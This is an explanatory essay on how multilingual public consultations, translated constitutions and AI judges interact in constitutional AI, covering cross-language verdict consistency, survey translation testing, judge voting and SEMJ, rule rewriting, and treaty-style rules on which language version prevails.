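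Global Dialogues is the closest to a worldwide version of the American consultation. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that also helped run Collective Constitutional AI, organises it. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes rounds of about 1,000 people from more than 70 countries, recruited in proportion to each region's population. Participants use Remesh to write answers and vote on one another's.

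Seven languages can't cover the first languages of people from 70 countries. Remesh allows up to ten, and participants who want a different one have to choose from those offered. A Yoruba speaker might therefore translate their thoughts into English before typing them. The export would record the English sentence as the original, and nobody could later determine what the participant would have written in Yoruba.

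The results have mostly been used to test models. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, reports that Meta, Cohere and government bodies used the findings to question their assumptions and plan evaluations. The organisation also turns public priorities into tests on its Weval platform, and says these tests have influenced how developers tuned their models. Participants' statements could affect a model's behaviour in this way without a judge applying a principle. The organisation's *Global Dialogues*, the page that announced the project, lists steering model development as one of the project's aims.

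The executive board of the Conference on the Future of Europe launched an online platform in 24 languages so that people across the EU could exchange ideas (European Commission, 2021). According to Decidim (2022), the project behind the platform's software, organisers prepared official information by hand in every language but relied on automatic translation for what participants wrote. A European Commission page credits the Commission's own service, eTranslation, with supporting this dialogue. The machine-translated version of the page carries a notice that the translation is only meant to give readers a general understanding. That may be enough to follow a debate, but a translation that conveys only the general meaning could miss the difference between "pry into" and "get involved in".

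Missions Publiques, a participation organisation, ran citizens' dialogues on the internet and AI that relied less on translation between participants. Participedia describes sessions that opened with briefing videos in local languages, continued with group discussions and ended with individual questionnaires. Organisers can prepare the videos and questionnaires carefully in advance, but people in one country don't vote on statements from people in another.

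For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Claude interviewed 80,508 users from 159 countries in 70 languages and then classified their answers. The participants didn't need to read one another's answers, so nothing had to be translated for them. But Claude had to interpret the answers consistently across all 70 languages, so it was acting as an AI judge and may have the same weaknesses as the others.

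Anthropic had a classifier rate each interview from 1 to 7 for its attitude to AI. About 64 percent of interviews from Western Europe counted as positive, compared with 76 percent from sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic suggests several explanations, including less concern about jobs and the enthusiasm of early adopters. The classifier may also give higher ratings in some languages, as many of Zhou, Resck and colleagues' judges did in languages with less text online. Many African participants probably answered in English or French, though, which would limit this effect. Comparing English-language interviews from both regions would help separate the effect of region from that of language.

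Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but it doesn't describe turning them into principles. OpenAI, by contrast, surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide for *Collective alignment* (2025), compared their views with its Model Spec and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. Since OpenAI uses the Model Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, a participant's view could influence a model through an amended sentence.

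A search found no multilingual consultation whose organisers published everything from the original statements to the translations, the votes and the principles a judge applied. Huang and colleagues released their anonymised data and code, so researchers could start by translating the 275 American statements into Spanish, asking Spanish speakers to vote on them, and checking which still passed.

### How surveys test translated questions

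Researchers who run international surveys have worked on a similar problem for decades. If 60 percent of people in one country agree with a statement and 45 percent agree in another, the researchers need to know whether the opinions differ or only the questions do.

Many multilingual surveys begin with team translation. The European Social Survey, for example, uses a procedure called TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two translators work independently, then meet a reviewer who knows the survey's subject to compare their versions line by line and discuss what each question is supposed to measure. An adjudicator makes the final choice, and the team records the reasons. For the Mexican statement, one translator might write "pry into" and the other "get involved in", and the team would notice the ambiguity from the disagreement.

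Researchers then pretest the questions on a small number of people. In a cognitive interview, the researcher asks respondents to explain a question in their own words or describe how they reached an answer. Anthropic (2026) found that 56 percent of 51,993 Americans worried about "cognitive dependency" on AI, meaning that people become unable to think for themselves. Anthropic plans to expand the survey abroad. Interviews in Spanish could show whether people understand *dependencia* in that sense or as something closer to addiction.

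The pilot for the first Global Dialogue checked timing, the flow of questions and the technology. It had 20 participants, about three for each of the seven languages. Even if the organisers had also asked about comprehension, three people might easily have missed a misleading word.

After collecting the answers, researchers can test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same attitude give the same answers, on average, whatever language they use. They need several questions about the same attitude. A common model treats the answer to each question as:

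answer = a + b × attitude + random variation

Here *a* is the question's starting level, and *b* is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude. The researchers first check that the same questions belong together in every language (configural invariance), then that each question's *b* is the same across languages (metric invariance), and finally that its *a* is too (scalar invariance). They need all three to compare average attitudes between languages.

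Suppose a question about privacy has a *b* of 0.7 in both languages, but an *a* of 1.0 in English and 0.5 in Spanish. People whose attitude is 4 will answer 3.8 on average in English and 3.3 in Spanish. The half-point difference comes from the question. Researchers can detect it because Spanish and English speakers who answer the other privacy questions alike will still differ on this one.

The test compares questions with one another, so it works only if at least some of them are translated well. If the answers to every Spanish question shift by the same half point, the test can't distinguish bad translations from a real difference in attitude.

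Consultations that produce constitutions make this kind of test difficult because they remove duplicate statements. Comparing five differently worded statements about privacy would help identify a faulty translation, but an organiser following Huang and colleagues' method would merge them into one. Keeping the votes on each statement and running the test before merging would help.

A more direct test would randomly assign bilingual participants to vote on either the original or the translation. Because assignment is random, a difference in agreement larger than chance would produce must come from the text or its language. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 85 to 75 percent agreement, the organiser would need about 250 people per version. Detecting a fall from 85 to 80 percent would take about 900 per version, nearly as many as took part in the whole American consultation. Bilingual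 people may be better than others at guessing the intended meaning of an awkward translation, so the test could understate the problem.

### What fairness requires

Huang and colleagues draw on the idea of procedural fairness, that people may accept rules they disagree with if the process doesn't give anyone an arbitrary advantage. In their consultation, everyone had an equal ability to write statements and vote. But when a consultation's primary language is English, English speakers have an advantage because moderators read their exact words, while they read a Spanish speaker's statement in machine translation.

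Konya and colleagues weighted their final results so that each side had equal influence, however many people took part. This corrects for unequal numbers, but it can't correct for one side having voted on a worse version of the text.

Organisers moderate, merge and reword statements in English as well as other languages, so the judge doesn't read anybody's exact words, but statements in other languages are also translated. Suppose rewording leaves 88.5 percent of statements needing no correction, as in *C3AI*, and translation into English does equally well. Then 88.5 percent of English statements would come through intact, but only about 78 percent of Spanish ones if errors at the two steps are independent. The real error rate for translation could be higher or lower, and careful checking would reduce it, but an unchecked extra step is very unlikely to make the average statement more faithful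 to the original.

Giving the judge each principle in the language of the people who proposed it could make matters worse for some of them. A weak judge may apply an English translation of a Yoruba principle more accurately than the original. If so, using the original would give Yoruba speakers less influence over the model.

The disagreement is about whether fairness concerns the text or its effects. The argument for the text is that people should be able to read and check the rule made in their name, especially where language is tied to identity and unequal power, as Konya and colleagues found in their dialogues. The argument for effects is that only the judge's labels train the model, so a principle in perfect Yoruba is of little use if the judge misapplies it. An organiser can partly satisfy both by publishing the principle in every participant's language and letting the judge use whichever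 version it applies best, but would still have to decide which version is authoritative.

Researchers can also measure effects. They could ask Spanish speakers to use the statements that Spanish-speaking participants originally wrote to choose between pairs of responses, then compare those choices with the AI judge's verdicts under the final principles. English speakers would do the same with the English statements. If the judge matched 85 percent of the English speakers' choices and 72 percent of the Spanish speakers', the process would be serving Spanish speakers less well, even if both groups had the same number of votes.

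The researchers would also need to know how often two people in each group agree, since a judge can't be expected to match people who disagree among themselves. If a gap remained, the same Spanish speakers could judge the pairs again under the final principle in Spanish, which would help show whether the wording or the judge caused it.

People can also contribute examples instead of statements. In India, the Collective Intelligence Project and its partners Karya and Microsoft Research have collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations for a project called Samiksha. The project tests models and doesn't write constitutions for them, but similar examples could show whether a judge's verdicts match what speakers of each language consider a good answer. Those speakers wouldn't first have to express their standards in English.

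## Making verdicts agree, and when they should differ

A developer can keep translation from changing the labels by giving the judge the principles only in English and each conversation in its original language. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* recommends English instructions by default. Translating them did not clearly improve Jev's accuracy, and it lengthened the input by 13.5 percent for exam answers, 27.1 percent for choices between two responses and 38.6 percent for ratings.

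Judging every conversation against the English principles removes only one source of disagreement, because the language of the conversation also affects the verdict. Fu and Liu's judges all worked from English prompts, and their verdicts on the same answers still varied between languages. Relying on the English text also means that any ambiguity in its wording affects every user. Spanish speakers who want to check the principles have to read them in English or trust a translation that the judge doesn't use.

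### Votes among judges

Another remedy is to let several judges vote. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu took the majority verdict of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. The table shows Fleiss' kappa between languages for the correct-or-incorrect marks.

| Task | Weakest of the three | Best of the three | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
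| Maths | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Translation | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Fu and Liu compare the vote with the weakest judge, since a developer might unknowingly pick that one. The vote improved on that judge by 0.12 to 0.25 on four of the five tasks. But it did worse than the best single judge on three tasks, and on all five when the judges gave scores from 1 to 5.

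The vote's kappa averages 0.29 over the table's five tasks, compared with 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 alone and 0.16 for Llama 3.3. The vote therefore mainly protects a developer from choosing Llama, and it requires three verdicts instead of one. A developer who can test the judges beforehand would do almost as well by using Qwen alone. As described earlier, every answer behind these kappas was correct, so a vote could rightly accept more answers and still have a lower kappa.

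In theory, a vote should help much more. Suppose each of three judges gets 10 percent of its verdicts wrong in each language, and the errors are independent across judges and languages. A single judge's English and Spanish verdicts would then differ 18 percent of the time, while the majority's verdicts would differ only about 5 percent of the time. But real judges tend to make the same mistakes. The study of Jev cites Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who found that passing verdicts from one judge to another helped little for this reason.

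### Votes across languages

A developer can also use one judge in several languages and combine its verdicts by vote. If every conversation is judged in the same set of languages, the user's language should matter much less. *When Languages Disagree*, published in June 2026, tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B on yes-or-no questions where guessing would score 50 percent. Voting lowered accuracy from 58.6 to 49.0 percent on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, and from 67.0 to 50.4 percent on Wino-X, a set of pronoun puzzles. It raised accuracy by about one point on the other four tests.

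The researchers conclude that verdicts in different languages are too noisy to combine by simple voting. But independent noise should mostly cancel out in a vote, so the errors were probably more systematic. Translation is one possible cause. In one Wino-X puzzle, a bag rips when a boy puts a toy in it, because "it" was too flimsy. German must use a different pronoun for the bag (*sie*) than for the toy (*es*), so a translator who picks the wrong one changes the correct answer. A judge could then assess the German sentence correctly and still cast a wrong vote.

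A vote also gives the languages a judge handles poorly the same weight as those it handles well. If a judge applies the privacy principle correctly in English and Spanish but not in Yoruba, Telugu or Burmese, the three wrong verdicts can outvote the two correct ones.

### SEMJ: using disagreement to reconsider

The same paper proposes SEMJ (self-evolving multilingual judge), a method that uses disagreement between languages as a reason to judge again. The judge translates the item into several randomly chosen languages (four in the main experiments) and gives a verdict with reasons for each version. Software then calculates the share of pairs of verdicts that match. With four languages, the share is 1 if all the verdicts agree and 0.5 if one differs from the rest, because only three of the six pairs then match.

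The process stops if the share is above 0.8, so with four versions, a single dissent triggers another round. In that round, the judge sees the earlier verdicts, the reasons for them and the agreement score, then assesses the item again. The process runs for at most three rounds and doesn't require retraining the judge.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. "Reconsidering" means that the judge reviewed its own verdict in the original language only.

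| Test | Judge alone | Vote across languages | Reconsidering | SEMJ | Kappa, alone → SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 58.6 | 49.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 | 0.40 → 0.45 |
| Wino-X | 67.0 | 50.4 | 68.8 | 72.9 | 0.22 → 0.39 |
| Wino-X-Mt | 49.0 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 50.4 | 0.26 → 0.32 |
| XStoryCloze | 74.5 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 78.8 | 0.24 → 0.32 |
| Belebele | 62.5 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 0.20 → 0.22 |
| MMLU-ProX | 56.2 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 0.55 → 0.57 |

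SEMJ raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average. Reconsidering in one language raised it by 1.4, so more than a third of the gain may come from reconsidering alone. Stronger judges also improved. On XStoryCloze, which tests story understanding, GPT-4.1 rose from 94.6 to 96.9 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 92.5 to 95.2.

The kappas are harder to interpret. If GPT-4.1 is right 94.6 percent of the time, its verdicts in two languages can differ on at most about 11 percent of items. The paper describes evenly split labels, so kappa would have to be at least 0.78, but the published figure is 0.29. Perhaps the researchers calculated kappa from whether each verdict was right or wrong instead of from the verdicts themselves. If so, GPT-4.1's raw agreement between languages rose from about 92.7 to 96.2 percent.

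SEMJ probably does better than voting because it keeps the reasons behind each verdict. One correct verdict in Italian would lose a vote to three wrong ones, but in SEMJ the judge can read the Italian reasons and change its verdict. When the versions mostly agreed, the judge changed about 6 percent of its verdicts after the first round, compared with about 18 percent when they disagreed more. Successful corrections tended to follow specific reasons grounded in the material.

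The paper also argues that languages contain complementary information, because the chance that at least one verdict is right rises as more languages are added. This is weak evidence when the questions are yes-or-no, because a judge that guessed at random in four languages would be right in at least one 94 percent of the time. The gain from using several languages over reconsidering in one is better evidence.

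SEMJ makes 16 calls to the model instead of one: four for translations and twelve for three rounds of four verdicts. The researchers suggest using the results to train a judge that needs less compute. Knowing when to stop adding rounds is a more serious problem for constitutional AI. Accuracy peaked at three rounds, but agreement kept rising with more. A developer applying "least invades privacy" has no answer key, so they might keep adding rounds because agreement is rising, without seeing that accuracy is falling.

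### Examples attached to each principle

A principle could also come with examples. The privacy principle might include the case of the neighbour who won't say where she works, with an explanation of why response A invades her privacy. A judge reading a vague translation of "invades" could then compare the responses before it with a concrete case.

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a collection of such precedents to guide models during and after training. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges who interpret rules through earlier cases. Cases help because people who dispute a principle can often agree on a particular example. Participants in a multilingual consultation could vote on the neighbour's case directly, and its meaning would probably survive translation better than the word "privacy".

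Neither work measures whether examples make verdicts more consistent between languages, and examples can have unexpected effects. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models decided whether new cases met a written policy after reading similar past cases. When the past cases had no recorded outcome, DeepSeek approved new cases 26 points less often after reading cases that deserved approval than after reading ones that deserved denial. It apparently penalized new cases for lacking things the deserving cases had, even if the rules didn't require them. An example attached to a principle should therefore probably state the verdict and the reason for it.

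Examples can also create false consistency. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) found that examples in the prompt raised some measures of consistency because models repeated the same answer indiscriminately. That experiment concerned models' own answers, but a judge could similarly copy the verdict in an example. Pairing each example with one with the opposite verdict would make copying easier to detect.

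### Sending uncertain verdicts elsewhere

Jev outputs a probability for each verdict, so a developer can keep the confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge. On exam answers, Jev was right 89.6 percent of the time overall and 98.5 percent when its confidence was at least 0.9, but only 47 percent of verdicts reached that level. On choices between two responses, keeping only the verdicts that met the same threshold raised accuracy from 74.6 to 84.0 percent and kept 53 percent of verdicts.

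When the researchers sent roughly the least confident tenth of exam verdicts to GPT-6.1, accuracy rose to 92.7 percent, compared with 90.2 percent when they sent the same number at random. Sending the least confident verdicts closes about half the accuracy gap between Jev and GPT-6.1. At published prices, this would cost around 11 cents per 1,000 verdicts, compared with 82 cents for using GPT-6.1 throughout.

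It gained nothing on choices between two responses, where GPT-6.1 is no better than Jev at matching human preferences. For principles about values, there may be no stronger judge, and people would have to review the comparisons instead. The study didn't test human review, but reviewing a tenth of the 182,831 comparisons in a dataset like Bai and colleagues', or about 18,300, would take roughly 600 hours at two minutes each. The reviewers would together need to speak every language in the data.

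Discarding the uncertain verdicts would take less work, but if a judge is less confident in Yoruba, the model would have fewer Yoruba labels to learn from. Confidence is also a poor guide to mistranslation, because a judge can confidently apply a mistranslated principle. It would be better to send a verdict to a person when the judge's verdicts differ between language versions of the same principle.

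### Rewriting a rule until its interpreters agree

The remedies so far leave the principle's wording unchanged. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) changed the wording, much as agencies and legislatures clarify a vague statute. They started with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution and worked on the five that caused the most disagreement.

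Their panel of interpreters was a single model, Qwen 2.5 32B, prompted to read each rule in 12 different ways based on legal methods of interpretation. One reading was narrow and kept closely to the text, for instance, and another was broad and followed the rule's purpose. Each interpreter decided whether a response complied with the rule. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

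Here p is the share of interpreters who think the response complies. Entropy is 0 if all 12 agree, 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split six to six.

A smaller model then read three conversations on which the interpreters had disagreed and wrote ten new versions of the rule. The panel tried each version on other disputed conversations, and the one with the lowest average entropy went into the next round. The process stopped after ten rounds, or sooner if the improvement was less than 0.01. In a second method, the researchers trained the rewriting model with a reward for agreement and a penalty for changing too much of the text.

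They tested the results on 5,000 new conversations:

| Subject of the rule | Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | Discourage and oppose them | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy and related rights | Respect them | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect it | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
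| Threats to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise reducing them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise reducing them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people checked the revisions, and for each of the ones shown here most of them found no substantial change in meaning. But the new rule on torture is clearly weaker. A recipe for soup doesn't discourage torture, so interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether it meets the original rule. It obviously doesn't promote torture, so it meets the revised one. (The paper's discussion describes this change the other way round, as a ban that became a duty, which contradicts the printed versions.)

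Part of the improvement may therefore come from rules that almost every response satisfies, or that almost none does. Entropy can't distinguish such a rule from a clear one, and neither can high raw agreement when nearly all labels are the same. He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its makers intended. A developer using their method should include many responses that clearly violate the original rule and check that the panel still rejects them.

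All of this took place in English, but the same test could compare a principle's language versions before a developer adopts it. The panel would apply the English and Spanish versions to the same responses, using the same 12 readings for each version. The difference due to language would be the entropy of all 24 verdicts on a response, minus the average of the English and Spanish entropies.

Suppose 10 of the 12 English interpreters think a response complies, but only two of the 12 Spanish ones do. Half of the 24 interpreters think it complies, which gives an entropy of 1. The entropy within each language is 0.65, so the difference due to language is 0.35, and the translation needs revising. If the interpreters split six to six in each language, the difference is 0. The Spanish version shares the ambiguity of the English one, so the principle itself needs rewriting.

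With five languages, 12 readings and 100 disputed responses, each candidate wording would need 6,000 verdicts. Developers should also include several English wordings as a baseline. People would still have to check the result, as survey translators do, because software that rewards agreement may remove the part of a principle that is hard to express in another language, such as the Mexican participant's objection to *helping* people pry.

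### When a different verdict is the right one

Sometimes the verdict ought to change between languages, though all these methods treat disagreement as a fault. The clearest examples come from medical advice. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, translated OpenAI's HealthBench conversations into Japanese, had GPT-4.1 answer them and graded the answers using the original English criteria, which doctors had written.

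One user with newly diagnosed diabetes asked what to eat. The Japanese answer recommended fish, lean meat, tofu and natto, a dish of fermented soybeans. The judge marked it down partly because it didn't mention foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Leaving out cottage cheese shouldn't count for much in advice to someone in Japan. But the verdict had some basis, because the answer also didn't recommend eating more protein to feel full, which the criterion required.

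Hisada and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash assess all 5,000 conversations and their criteria. It labeled 82 percent of the conversations suitable for Japan without changes, but only 39 percent of the criteria. No doctor checked these labels.

The follow-up, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), adapted 79 conversations and their criteria to Japanese medicine, and this time doctors reviewed every change. It then compared the adapted criteria with a machine translation of the originals. In 44 cases the conversation was the same in both versions, so a judge could grade identical responses under both sets of criteria.

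| Change to the criterion | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (graded again) | 7.3% |
| New translation, same substance | 10.7% |
| Adapted to Japan | 25.5% |

A new translation changed only about three percentage points more verdicts than regrading did, while adaptation to Japan changed about 18 percentage points more. So for these criteria, most of the change came from differences in medicine and institutions rather than wording. But some came from correcting the original criteria, because the doctors also found mistakes in them, such as deducting points for good first aid.

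In one case, a user had acute chest pain. The translated criterion, originally written for a Brazilian conversation, required the response to give Brazil's emergency numbers. None of the 54 responses met it, but 48 met an adapted criterion that asked for Japan's number, 119. A model trained on labels from the translated criterion could learn to give people in Japan a number that doesn't work there.

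Most of this did not show up in the averages. The adapted criteria raised the 18 models' scores by only 0.027 on average and left their ranking mostly unchanged, so a developer who compared only overall scores would conclude that translation was good enough.

### One standard for everyone, or several

The chest pain case may not need two standards. A criterion requiring "the emergency number where the user is" would apply the same principle in both Brazil and Japan, but the judge would need to know the user's location.

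The same is true of many harms that seem to depend on culture. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha and colleagues asked native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm as global or local. People across the world recognise a global harm, such as help with suicide, as harmful. A local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge to recognise fully. For example, the writer of one Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an Indigenous group in the Philippines who have long been left out of the education system.

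About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local, with shares ranging from 19 percent in Arabic to 49 percent in Filipino. "Local" here describes who is likely to notice the harm, not where the harm is acceptable. Someone in Canada who knew about the Badjao would probably object to the question too. A judge with the necessary knowledge could apply the same principle everywhere.

Training on local examples also seems to help with global harms. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preference pairs, with safety examples making up 15 percent of the data:

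| Safety examples | Harmful answers, local prompts | Harmful answers, global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

This suggests that a developer doesn't have to choose between protecting against local and global harms. However, the judge was GPT-4, which found fewer harmful answers than people did. For the model trained on both kinds of examples, people rated 30.5 percent of a sample harmful, while GPT-4 rated 14.4 percent harmful. The researchers warn that such a judge may be poorly calibrated for local prompts in particular, so the low figures for local harms may be underestimates.

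Cases are harder when people know the same facts and still disagree. For example, some people would consider the request for an adult sister's medical results a serious invasion of her privacy, while others would see it as a family matter.

The first argument for a single standard is that the sister's interest in keeping the results private doesn't depend on the language in which her brother asks for them. Language is also a bad proxy for values. Spanish speakers in Mexico City and Madrid may disagree with each other, and many people who hold a minority view speak the majority's language. And if the standard changes with the language, a user who dislikes the English verdict can ask again in Chinese.

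The best reply is that no single standard is neutral. Somebody has to decide whether privacy belongs to the individual or the family, and if the constitution is in English, that person's assumptions will probably be Anglo-American. Calling the result universal hides that choice. The HealthBench criterion about diabetes shows how easily this happens, even in a list of foods.

Someone who defends a single standard can accept this and still object to having several. If English assumptions shaped the rule, they can argue, people from other countries should help rewrite it, which is the purpose of multilingual consultations. Letting the standard vary by language holds each group to its own majority's rule and leaves the sister unprotected in some groups. Someone who favours several standards can reply that a worldwide vote would also impose a majority's view, on far more people.

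Neither side has a reason to let the verdict depend on translation. If a constitution should treat family privacy differently in different places, its text should state where and why, so that people can dispute the difference. A difference that appears only because the Chinese word for privacy has other connotations is an accident, even if some Chinese users prefer the result.

Developers could test whether verdicts vary for good reasons by changing the user's language and location separately. For the chest pain case, they would use four versions, with a Japanese speaker and a Portuguese speaker each placed in Japan and in Brazil. The right emergency number depends only on the country. If the judge requires Brazil's number whenever the conversation is in Portuguese, it is inferring the user's location from their language.

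### Which text prevails

Even a carefully checked constitution may mean different things in two languages. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) recognises two ways to deal with this problem in treaties. The parties can agree that one language version prevails if the texts conflict. Otherwise, all authenticated versions have equal authority. Readers then presume that they mean the same thing, and if ordinary interpretation can't remove a difference, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

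An AI developer could name one version of the constitution, such as the English one, as authoritative and publish the others for information. The judge would use only the English version, so a mistake in the Spanish translation could never affect a label. This takes little work and settles any dispute about which version applies. But a Spanish speaker who relied on a mistranslated rule would be wrong about what it said. To be fair to such readers, the developer would have to test the translations as described above, correct them publicly and keep a dated record of every version.

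EU law takes the other approach and treats the versions in all 24 official languages as equally authentic. The European Court of Justice faced a conflict between versions in 1969, when there were only four official languages, in *Stauder v City of Ulm*. A scheme offered cheap butter to people on welfare. The German and Dutch versions required a coupon bearing the recipient's name, while the French and Italian ones required only that the coupon refer to the individual. Stauder objected to revealing his name to shopkeepers. The versions were split two to two, so a majority rule could not have settled the case. The court considered the scheme's purpose and chose the less intrusive reading, because it was enough to achieve that purpose.

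A constitution with equally authentic texts would need to state the purpose of each principle, since "least invades privacy" alone doesn't show whether the aim is to protect individuals or households. Constitutional AI has no equivalent of the legislative history that courts use to resolve ambiguity, as He et al. point out. The constitution would also need someone with the authority to settle conflicts between versions and amend every version afterwards. An AI judge could help find these conflicts by applying all the versions to the same responses, but it shouldn't settle them by majority vote. If 20 of 24 versions are translations of the same English draft, their agreement may only repeat the draft's mistake.

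Developers could give every language version equal authority in drafting and disputes, and still have the judge read only the version it applies best. Having it read every version for every label would multiply the cost by 24. If a Yoruba speaker later showed that the Yoruba text protects the sister and the English one doesn't, developers couldn't dismiss the complaint by pointing to the English. They would have to decide which reading serves the principle's purpose, correct the text the judge uses and relabel the affected comparisons.
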